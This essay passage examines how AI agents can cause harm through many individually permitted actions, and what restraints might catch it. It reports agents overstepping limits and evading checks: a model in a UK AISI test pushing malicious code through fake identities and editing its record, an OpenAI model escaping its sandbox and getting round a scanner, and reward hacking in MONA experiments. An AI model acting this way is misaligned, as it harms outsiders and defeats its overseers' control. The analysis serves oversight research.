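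That might be fine if an alarm leads only to a form or a polite question, but the IRS emptied Carole Hinders's account before asking about her deposits.

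## AI agents whose actions are checked one at a time

Scientific American describes AI agents as models that are connected to tools and carry out tasks in many steps on their own. The tools let a model run commands on a computer, edit files, send messages or buy things. Many restraints on agents judge these actions one by one, like a bank that checks each cash deposit but never the day's total.

### The loop and where the checks sit

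An agent works in a loop. A person gives the model a task, and the model proposes an action, such as a command that deletes a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then proposes another action, and so on until it reports that it has finished or someone stops it. If the text becomes too long for the model to read at once, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, a process developers call compaction.

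A single-action check reviews each action an agent proposes before the agent takes it. The simplest is an approval prompt, which shows the user what the agent proposes to do and waits for a yes or no. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, explains that its programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). A user who gets tired of answering can grant a standing permission, which approves a whole kind of action in advance. A filter is a rule or a second AI model that blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. A per-action limit blocks any action above a certain size or sends it to a person.

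A sandbox, by contrast, is a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach, no matter what it tries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure them for each new thing the agent needs.

Some single-action checks take context into account. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code's filter checks what unsaved work exists. But it still evaluates each action separately.

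### Sixty changes of $400

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud bill, the monthly rent it pays for computers and storage in someone else's data centre. The agent can make changes worth up to $500 a month by itself and needs a manager's approval for anything larger. Over a weekend it makes sixty changes worth $400 each:

| Changes | What the agent switches off | Monthly saving | The case for each change |
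|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Test servers | $10,000 | Nobody has used it for weeks |
| 26–40 | Standby copies of databases | $6,000 | The main database works, and there are backups |
| 41–50 | Detailed activity logs | $4,000 | Nobody reads them |
| 51–60 | Backups | $4,000 | Nobody has needed one for two years |

The agent has switched off $24,000 of services, 48 times the limit, without asking anyone. It followed the rule every time and may not have been trying to get around it. Companies rent cloud services in small units, so many of the things an agent might switch off cost only a few hundred dollars each, just as the shop that deposits its takings daily has only $9,000 to deposit each day. Switching off an $800 service in two halves to avoid asking would have been much closer to structuring, but the log might have looked the same.

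The company can no longer recover from a broken disk, which is worse than the money. Either the standby copies or the backups would have been enough, but the agent removed both. Removing the standby copies was defensible while the backups still existed. By the time the agent reached the backups, they were the only means of recovery left, and a check that tested only whether a change was worth more than $500 could not detect this. An overall budget would have stopped this agent, but the company could lose its data in the same way through two $5 changes.

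The example counts as salami slicing because the manager would have refused the sixty changes as a single request. But the agent was only trying to lower the bill. Nobody wanted the company to lose its means of recovery, so that loss is closer to drift. If the manager pointed out the damage, a slicer would resist undoing it. An agent without a hidden aim might readily agree to undo it, but that would not bring back deleted backups.

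### What users approve

Lowering the limit to $300 would have sent all sixty changes to the manager. Whether that would have helped depends on how people respond to a long series of requests, and Anthropic has published several figures on this.

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93 percent. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous and each took thirty seconds to read properly, a user would spend more than eight hours reading for every dangerous command. For many people that would be a poor use of time, even if that command could do real damage.

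To measure attention more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. About 17 percent refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after fifty or more prompts.

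The testers worked in an environment made for the study, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects and may have paid less attention. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic filter that it wanted customers to use. But low stakes less easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

Suppose the manager in the cloud example has to approve all sixty changes and, by the last ten, which remove backups, has a 5 percent chance of questioning each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that the manager questions at least one removal is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because switching off one old backup looks much less alarming than the commands in the study, and a manager who has approved the first removal has a precedent for the second.

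Users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that the manager might have done better with one page listing all sixty changes than with sixty prompts. The evidence is only suggestive, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and because asking for a new plan before work starts wastes very little work.

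### Permissions that grow

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic counts 5 percent who allow every command and another 43 percent whose rules allow, for example, any Python program. The two are nearly equivalent in practice, since a Python program can delete files or start other programs. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips the permission checks.

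A user might write such a rule to avoid being asked about one harmless action and unintentionally give the agent unrestricted access to the computer. The responder then raises its own threshold without any pressure from a slicer.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents and models. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, and users with around 750 sessions did so more than 40 percent of the time. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

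These figures suggest that users steadily give up control, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be monitoring the work as a whole instead of approving each step, which could make it easier to notice where a series of steps is heading. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The averages can't separate these explanations.

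Since August 2026, most individual and small-team customers have started new Claude Code sessions in "auto mode", in which a filter judges each action and the user sees far fewer prompts. In the study with the testers, the filter blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions got longer. The filter blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the filter allowed.

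This largely solves the problem of fatigue, but a filter can still pass sixty changes if it classifies each one as harmless. Claude Code does count blocked actions, and it goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session. That helps with an agent that keeps trying forbidden things, but the count leaves out allowed actions, whatever their combined effect, so in the cloud example it would probably stay at zero.

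In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units of running software) and delete training jobs that were using hundreds of specialised chips. The filter flagged the commands before they ran. The problem was easier to catch than the one in the cloud example with the $500 limit, because the agent used a few sweeping commands. An agent that isn't trying to hide anything will often do this, since one command for two thousand items takes less work than two thousand commands. Harm seems more likely to build up unnoticed when the work comes in pieces, as with purchases, customer requests, or services that the agent has to assess separately.

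### The July 2026 test

In an alarming recent case, an agent acted against outsiders during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave agents a simulated computer network and asked them to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran two versions of the test 122 times with seven models. It let the models use the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking because it wanted to see the most they could do.

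In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted beyond the limits of the test in nine of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install, which is called a supply-chain attack. It picked a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes, and researched the project's maintainers. It submitted a change containing the malicious code, then created several fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can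 Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent then used another fake account to discredit Demir.

When people challenged the change in public, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

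Parts of this resemble salami slicing. Opening an account, proposing a change and commenting on someone else's proposal are all ordinary on GitHub, and the fake identities made one party look like several, as the invented businesses did in the API Trade fraud. But the central step, proposing a malicious change, was a clear breach by itself, however few accounts supported it, and Demir could recognise the change as malicious by examining it alone. The agent also doesn't seem to have moved towards the attack gradually. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, it decided to use a supply-chain attack to solve the challenge, then created an account and approached the maintainer.

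The agent was also not staying below a threshold that anyone enforced. AISI had not told it to avoid deceiving people or to keep its activities off the open internet, and was not monitoring its actions as they happened. AISI's security team noticed only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The incident is therefore a reason to have working checks on single actions. A rule against creating accounts on outside websites would have interfered with the plan near the beginning, without any need to assess the combined effect of several actions.

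Some work carried over from one run to another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material. Later agents found and used these. An agent that starts with a fake account has one fewer forbidden action to take, and a reviewer who examined only the later run could miss how the account was created.

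### How Mythos 5 described its targets

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), also found what looks like drift in how the agent described its situation. The researchers replayed the incident with simulated responses in place of the real internet and asked the model at intervals whether the maintainer was a real person. As the task went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

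Compaction may have contributed. The agent's summaries used words such as "persona" for real people, and a model that continues from such a summary starts with the mistake. This is a little like the shifting baseline of salami slicing, but here the description of the facts shifts.

But it can't be the main explanation for the attack. The researchers replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in all 25 trials, so it didn't need to be led to the attack gradually. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. When the researchers asked it separately, in many of the trials without that section, it said that an attack would harm a real person.

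Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", because all 15 kinds of bad argument they listed supported the conclusion that would let it continue, which was that the maintainer was simulated. In one of the most common, the model pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers have such files. A tendency like this could also contribute to gradual harm, since an agent that can always find a reason for the next step may never stop, but the study didn't test this.

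### A hundred simulated attacks

The same researchers also built 100 simulated security challenges, to find out how common such attacks were. In each, a model received a legitimate target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They then recorded how far the model went against people outside the challenge, on a scale of five stages that starts with researching an outsider and ends with trying to deliver malicious code. These are the shares of runs that reached the last stage:

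| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The first two of the scale's five stages affect no one outside the challenge. Every stage from the third, in which the agent creates a fake identity, is out of bounds by itself, so the scale doesn't measure how individually acceptable steps add up to harm. The table shows how often each model completed a series of breaches, and a check that caught any one of them could have stopped the series.

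All the models often researched outsiders. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra went no further, they mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, so they seem to have recognised a line between researching outsiders and attacking them. When Mythos 5 held back, it mainly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account, and its only limit was often what it was able to do.

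The low rates for newer models may be partly misleading, because those models more often suspected that the challenge was a test of their conduct. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have behaved better if it had thought the targets were real, since it stated in 89 percent of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

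### Rare breaches over many tasks

An agent that rarely breaks the rules will probably still break one eventually if it gets enough tasks. Suppose an agent used a password or a file from outside its sandbox in 3 percent of its tasks, independently each time. The chance of at least one such violation in a hundred tasks would be about 95 percent. This problem differs from the cloud example because each violation clearly breaks a rule by itself, and one is enough to cause trouble. A better check on single actions would reduce that risk directly.

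### How much evidence there is of accumulation

There is little direct evidence that agents cause serious harm through individually acceptable actions. Each tester in Anthropic's study faced one obviously dangerous command, and AISI's 100 scenarios measure progress through acts that were mostly already forbidden.

Anthropic's figures from real use have the same limitation. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each from 0 to 10. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that scored 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a company's working database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4 percent. The comparison is useful for choosing between the two kinds of check, though users weren't assigned to them at random. But a session counted only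 if a single action scored 7 or more, so sixty changes that each scored 1 could have left a company without backups and not been included in the figures.

Such a session might not have been in the sample. To the extent that the safety systems flag suspicious actions, they will tend to miss a session in which every action looks reasonable, much as the authorities miss the smallest card frauds. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such sessions are rare.

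A more direct test would give agents long tasks in which every available action passes the check but some combinations leave the user much worse off. The researchers would compare the final result with what the user wanted, and would also show the whole series of actions to other users as a single request. If people approved the steps but refused the whole series, that would count as salami slicing here, whatever the agent intended. Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of prompts and 39 percent of plans, which gives some reason to expect this result, although deciding on a plan is quite different from deciding on a prompt.

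How long the harm would stay hidden depends on what people normally measure. In the cloud example, the manager would see the $24,000 on the next monthly bill, and would probably be pleased. The missing backups wouldn't appear on any bill, and the company might not discover they were missing until it needed one.

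## Restraints that count what an AI agent's actions add up to

In the cloud example, all sixty changes passed because the $500 limit applied to each change separately, and each $400 change was under it. A developer can instead set limits for the whole task, or train the agent with a penalty for the harm it does. Either way, someone has to decide how to add up the harm from separate steps, and some methods that look reasonable reward the agent for splitting a harmful action into smaller ones.

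### What splitting does to a penalty

Many developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which software scores an agent's behaviour and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If harm lowers the score, training favours whichever route to the goal has the smallest penalty, so an agent can learn to split up harm without any intention of evading a rule. Suppose it can do harm of size 10 in one step, or in ten steps of size 1:

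| Charge for harm of size d | One step of 10 | Ten steps of 1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| d² | 100 | 10 | Splitting pays |
| d | 10 | 10 | Splitting makes no difference |
| d, plus 2 for every step | 12 | 30 | Splitting costs extra |
| d, but nothing below 5 | 10 | 0 | Small steps are free |
| Increase in the square of the running total | 100 | 100 | Splitting makes no difference |

Large harms are often disproportionately bad. For example, losing all ten backups is much more than ten times as bad as losing one. This is a reason to base the penalty on the square of the total harm. If the developer squares the harm of each step separately, a hundred steps of 0.1 add up to a penalty of only 1. If each step's penalty is instead the amount it adds to the square of the running total, the first step of 1 adds 1, the second adds 3 and the tenth adds 19. These penalties sum to 100, and the sum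 is the same however the agent divides the work.

A fixed penalty per step pushes the agent towards a few large actions, which are easier to notice, like the sweeping commands that Anthropic's filter caught. But unless the penalty applies only to harmful steps, the agent could also improve its score by skipping useful precautions, such as checking that a backup exists before deleting the original.

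### Where to measure from

All these penalties need a measure of harm, and harm is a change from some baseline. Researchers studied the choice of baseline in 2018 and 2019, mostly with simple simulated agents in small grids. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reduced the agent's reward by a penalty that grew with the distance between the current state of the world and a baseline state. They used a penalty rather than a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. The penalty is meant to discourage avoidable changes, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

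The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. Comparing against it counts all the agent's changes, but also changes that other people make. In one of the simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the person eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the sushi off the belt first. Similarly, an agent cutting a cloud bill might stop an employee from deleting an old server.

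Another option is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The person then gets the sushi, but the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. Suppose it earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off the end of a belt. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase keeps adding to the penalty. The agent scores highest by saving the vase, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. In the cloud example, an agent rewarded once for each saving might switch the servers back on afterwards.

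*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a baseline that moves with the agent. The penalty at each step depends on how acting differs from doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for a change only when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing it later. But earlier changes become part of the baseline, as they did for the parents on the river bank.

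A moving baseline favours slicing mainly when a developer combines it with a threshold or squares each step separately. If every step is penalised in full, ten steps of 1 still add up to a penalty of 10, even though the baseline has moved ten times. The total falls to zero if steps that small are below the threshold and go unpenalised.

A moving baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact when the software compares acting with doing nothing. When the vase later breaks, the baseline already includes the agent's earlier action, so the vase breaks there too. Turner and colleagues give an example with an off-switch. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the penalty measures how much an action changes its ability to stay on. With their experiments' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the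 switch immediately is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is 250. In the tests, the agent version using this simple comparison failed the off-switch task.

The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing for a while after each choice, and compare the two futures. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, because comparing the futures at only one moment would miss anything that happens after it. This is feasible on a small grid, but in a company it would require a model that could predict, for example, when a disk will fail.

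### Measuring lost options

The two groups also had to decide what to compare. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, but this reaches its maximum after any irreversible act. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can break ninety-nine more without increasing its penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead average how much harder it has become to reach each possible state of the world, so breaking a hundred vases brings a larger penalty than breaking one.

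Turner and colleagues measure changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. With Qᵢ for how well the agent could achieve goal i in future, the penalty for an action is

Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

before scaling. The researchers generated the goals at random, usually thirty at a time, and found that as few as five could be enough to discourage side effects. Many goals depend on the same things, so an agent that breaks equipment becomes worse at most of them. The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without paying for it.

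This suggests a better measure than dollars for the cloud example. While the backup exists, removing a standby copy hardly affects the company's ability to recover its data, so the penalty is small. Removing the backup next destroys that ability and incurs a large penalty, even if the baseline moves at every step. The method could catch this harmful combination without anyone listing it in advance, as long as some of the goals depend on recovering the data. But it requires estimating what the agent could achieve in every situation, which is far easier for a grid than for a company's computers.

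Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language models by replacing those estimates with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple rules. Each overseer scores a proposed action and a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences, multiplied by a weight λ that sets how cautious the agent is. After each action, the software updates the weight:

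new λ = old λ + η(loss − target)

The loss measures how bad the outcome was, from 0 to 1, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.05, an outcome with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95η, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η. Nineteen harmless outcomes therefore cancel one with a loss of 1, much as normal readings bring a CUSUM back down.

Overman and Bayati prove that, as long as a very cautious agent would be safe, the long-run average loss stays at or below the target even if someone picks the hardest possible situations. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target. But the guarantee covers only losses that the system records. If nobody recognises the harm in the sixty changes, each one counts as a harmless outcome and lowers λ, so the agent is least cautious when it reaches the backups. The programming tests also used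 separate tasks, so they didn't measure how harm builds up within one long task.

### Training an agent without later payoffs

An alternative to penalizing harmful steps is to remove the agent's reason for taking a step whose payoff comes later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this in training, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Google DeepMind researchers developed it against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, at least two of the steps are necessary for the high score, but none is enough by itself.

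Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step with rewards that arrive later. If a harmless-looking first step makes a highly rewarded second step possible, training reinforces both, even if no human understands the connection. MONA credits each step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help.

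In Maass's model, g stands for the further gains that can make a small step worthwhile. Ordinary training includes all of these gains, but MONA limits them to the ones the overseer foresees and approves of.

The researchers compared the two methods in three settings:

| Setting | The agent's task | What ordinary training taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write correct but very easy tests, then a poor program that passes them |
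| Loans | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hide the nationality in the wording of the summary |
| Moving boxes | Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera with one box, then push in both for a double reward |

The loan experiment comes closest to salami slicing. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training stopped mentioning nationality, but it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. A slightly gloomy summary looks harmless, and so does a refusal based on one. To find the discrimination, the researchers had to change the nationality,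 keep everything else the same, and see whether the decision changed.

With MONA, the agent's decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change them. In the programming task, it earned a lower measured reward than the ordinarily trained agent, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both methods used the same feedback, but they differed in whether rewards for the second step could affect what the agent learned about the first.

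These experiments are small, so they give limited evidence about a method meant for very capable agents. The loan and programming tasks had two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a weak model by current standards. The box-moving task was longer but took place on a toy grid.

The result also depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In one variation, a fixed copy of a model made a decision from each loan summary, and the researchers rated the summary by whether that decision was right. The agent soon went back to hiding nationality in the tone, because those summaries led to better-scoring decisions. An overseer therefore has to judge beforehand whether a step looks sensible, without using its actual results, which most managers would consider essential information.

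MONA also reduces an agent's performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which in 2016 made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake. An overseer would probably not have approved of the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, but they thought it might become necessary once agents could find harmful strategies that people can't recognise.

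In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried to replace the ideal overseer in the box-moving task with one that had learned from examples. In the original data, the agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 percent of the time. With MONA and the ideal overseer, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's best learned overseer, the agent also didn't cheat, but it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. These were pilot runs of at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with around a million in the original, so the agent may not have had time to learn. Because it could barely push one box into the hole, the result is weak evidence that the overseer would stop it from pushing in two.

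MONA wouldn't necessarily help in the cloud example either. Each of the sixty changes saves $400 immediately, so the agent has a reason to make it even without a later payoff. The overseer would still have to notice that the backups had become the only means of recovery. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to use steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, although this gives the overseer more steps to evaluate.

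### Budgets for the whole task

Most companies that use agents don't train them, but they can limit what an agent may do over a whole task. The simplest limit is a total budget. A budget of $5,000 a month for all changes combined would have stopped the cloud agent after twelve changes, when only some test servers were off.

Because cheap changes can still do serious harm, *CASEL* (2026) proposes a ledger that adds up expected harm instead of money. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. The agent cannot directly carry out a step that would take the total over the budget.

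Suppose the budget is 30 and the software estimates the expected harm of each of the sixty changes in the cloud example at 0.4. The total is 24, so the ledger allows them all. But if each of the ten backup removals has an expected harm of 20, because the standby copies are gone, the true total is 220. With correct estimates, the first fifty changes would have used 20 of the budget, and the ledger would have blocked the first backup removal.

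*CASEL* proves that the total expected harm from the steps the agent carries out directly stays within the budget, as long as no step's estimated harm is below its true expected harm, given what is known at that step. Estimates that are only right on average aren't enough, because some will be too low, and an agent that looks for steps with low estimates will tend to choose those.

A limit on the number of attempts helps most when an agent would otherwise keep trying an impossible task. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) treats a task as a race between finishing, stopping safely and doing something outside the permitted scope. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of going out of scope. If each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of ending the task safely, the agent goes out of scope in only about 2 percent of tasks, and a limit of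 50 attempts would hardly change that because nearly all the tasks end sooner. If the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, the chance of going out of scope is about 63 percent after 500 attempts, and the same limit would reduce it to just under 10 percent.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such persistence in an internal model built to work for very long periods. In one test, the model was instructed to post results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, then posted the results publicly on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions required. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

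Stopping an agent at its limit can cause problems. If it is halfway through moving a database, the company may be left with two incomplete copies. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) combines a cap on total cost with a rule that the agent must leave a recoverable output, because a budget alone can't prevent the agent from spending everything and producing nothing usable.

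Permissions can also expire. A user may grant a standing permission with only one job in mind, and if the permission ends with that job, later tasks won't inherit it. But expiry makes users approve things more often, and people who renew a permission every Monday may soon stop reading it.

### Reviewing the full record

A budget tracks a task by a number, but some harmful combinations of actions have no obvious number to track. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) distinguishes local violations, which a reviewer can recognise from one proposed action, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by also looking at earlier events. Sending a file to a forbidden address is a local violation. Sending slides to clients may be normal, but an agent would commit a cumulative violation if it read a confidential salary list, calculated the average for each small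 team and sent a client a slide containing those averages.

The proposed remedy is to record each file's origins and carry them over to any new file the agent makes from it. The slide can then still be traced to the salary list when the agent asks to send it, even after several conversions. This works well for tracing information, but it wouldn't by itself reveal that the company had removed two independent safeguards, because the standby copies and the backups may have no file in common.

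The record should come from the software that carries out the actions, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as Mythos 5's summaries were in the AISI test. A record is still needed when the agent completes its task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls it "harmful success" when a coding agent completes a harmless task but also does unintended damage, such as deleting unrelated files. Users may be less likely to look for the damage because the agent did what they asked.

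OpenAI began reviewing whole records after incidents with its long-running model. In one, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then found a way to continue that the scanner didn't detect, and openly wrote that it was doing so to get round the scanner. This incident is much closer to structuring than the cloud example, because the model changed the form of its actions to avoid a check. OpenAI presents the incident as a case in which each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

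OpenAI paused the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole series of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity.

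OpenAI gave no detection rates, and the model didn't necessarily misbehave in the same way in each replay. One of the missed actions was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so calling it low severity seems fair given the outcome, though the label seems to understate the risk.

### Pausing before irreversible steps

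If reviewing everything takes too long, a user can review only the steps that would be hard to undo. In the cloud example, the agent would ask before deleting the ten backups and make the fifty other changes without asking. One request covering all ten deletions would be better than ten separate requests, since people tire of prompts.

But it isn't always obvious which steps are irreversible. The company can turn its activity logs back on, but it will never have entries for the weeks they were off. It can create a new standby copy from the main database, but only while the main database still works. A check that classifies each action in advance could reasonably classify both changes as reversible.

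Companies can avoid some of these judgments by making more actions reversible. If a cloud provider keeps deleted backups for thirty days, the manager has a month to notice the mistake, and the agent can keep working in the meantime. In Maass's terms, this raises v, the probability that a response can undo the change. Storing the deleted data costs money, which the agent was supposed to save. The delay helps only if somebody checks within the thirty days, and it can't undo a sent email or a payment.

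### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave when no outside limit applies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires a "scope of autonomy" that the agent and user both understand. The scope covers the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, including time and money spent, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a form software can check, with fields such as the tools allowed, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope needs a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope.

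In one example, a user asks an AI assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations, so that it won't need to ask about each taxi. OpenAI warns that confirming trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

An agent that delegates work must also keep its helpers within the same scope, so it can't gain a second budget by starting a second agent. It must ask before going outside the scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. Within the scope, OpenAI wants the agent to minimise irreversible side effects, for example by making a backup first or archiving emails instead of deleting them.

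*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, was published by Anthropic in January 2026. It generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate a situation, though it accepts that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. It asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Claude should also respect standards the user never mentions, such as staying in the same programming language.

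The two approaches would help with different parts of the cloud example. Under OpenAI's rules, the manager could set a total limit on the changes and check afterwards whether the agent had kept to it. But if the manager approved "reduce the cloud bill by $24,000" without thinking about backups, the agent could stay within that limit and still leave the company exposed. Anthropic asks the agent to realise that a company wants to keep its data even when it asks only for a lower bill. That could prevent the damage, but it's harder to check in advance, and an agent that judges each change separately might find all sixty reasonable and miss their combined effect. OpenAI also asks its models to consider unstated intentions, so the two approaches differ in emphasis.

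OpenAI and Anthropic both treat inaction as a fallback, but one with drawbacks. OpenAI tells its models to default to inaction when two of its most basic rules conflict. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to comply with a genuine request from Anthropic to pause, since stopping is rarely harmful, but they also write that being unhelpful is never "trivially" safe. A penalty that assumes doing nothing has no drawbacks leaves out the risks of being unhelpful.

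These documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and found violations in 15.2 percent of runs, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The violation rate was 38.8 percent for ambiguous requests and averaged 8.4 percent for the other kinds of task. Among models that completed similar shares of the tasks, the rate differed by a factor of 4.7. The higher rate for ambiguous requests supports agreeing on the scope before work starts, although clear requests also led to violations.

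### Useful work also comes in small steps

One objection to all these restraints is that nearly every long task consists of many small steps. A programmer may make a thousand edits to build a website, which together produce a large change that no single edit would. If the system flags actions merely because they add up to a large change, it will interrupt the best work most often.

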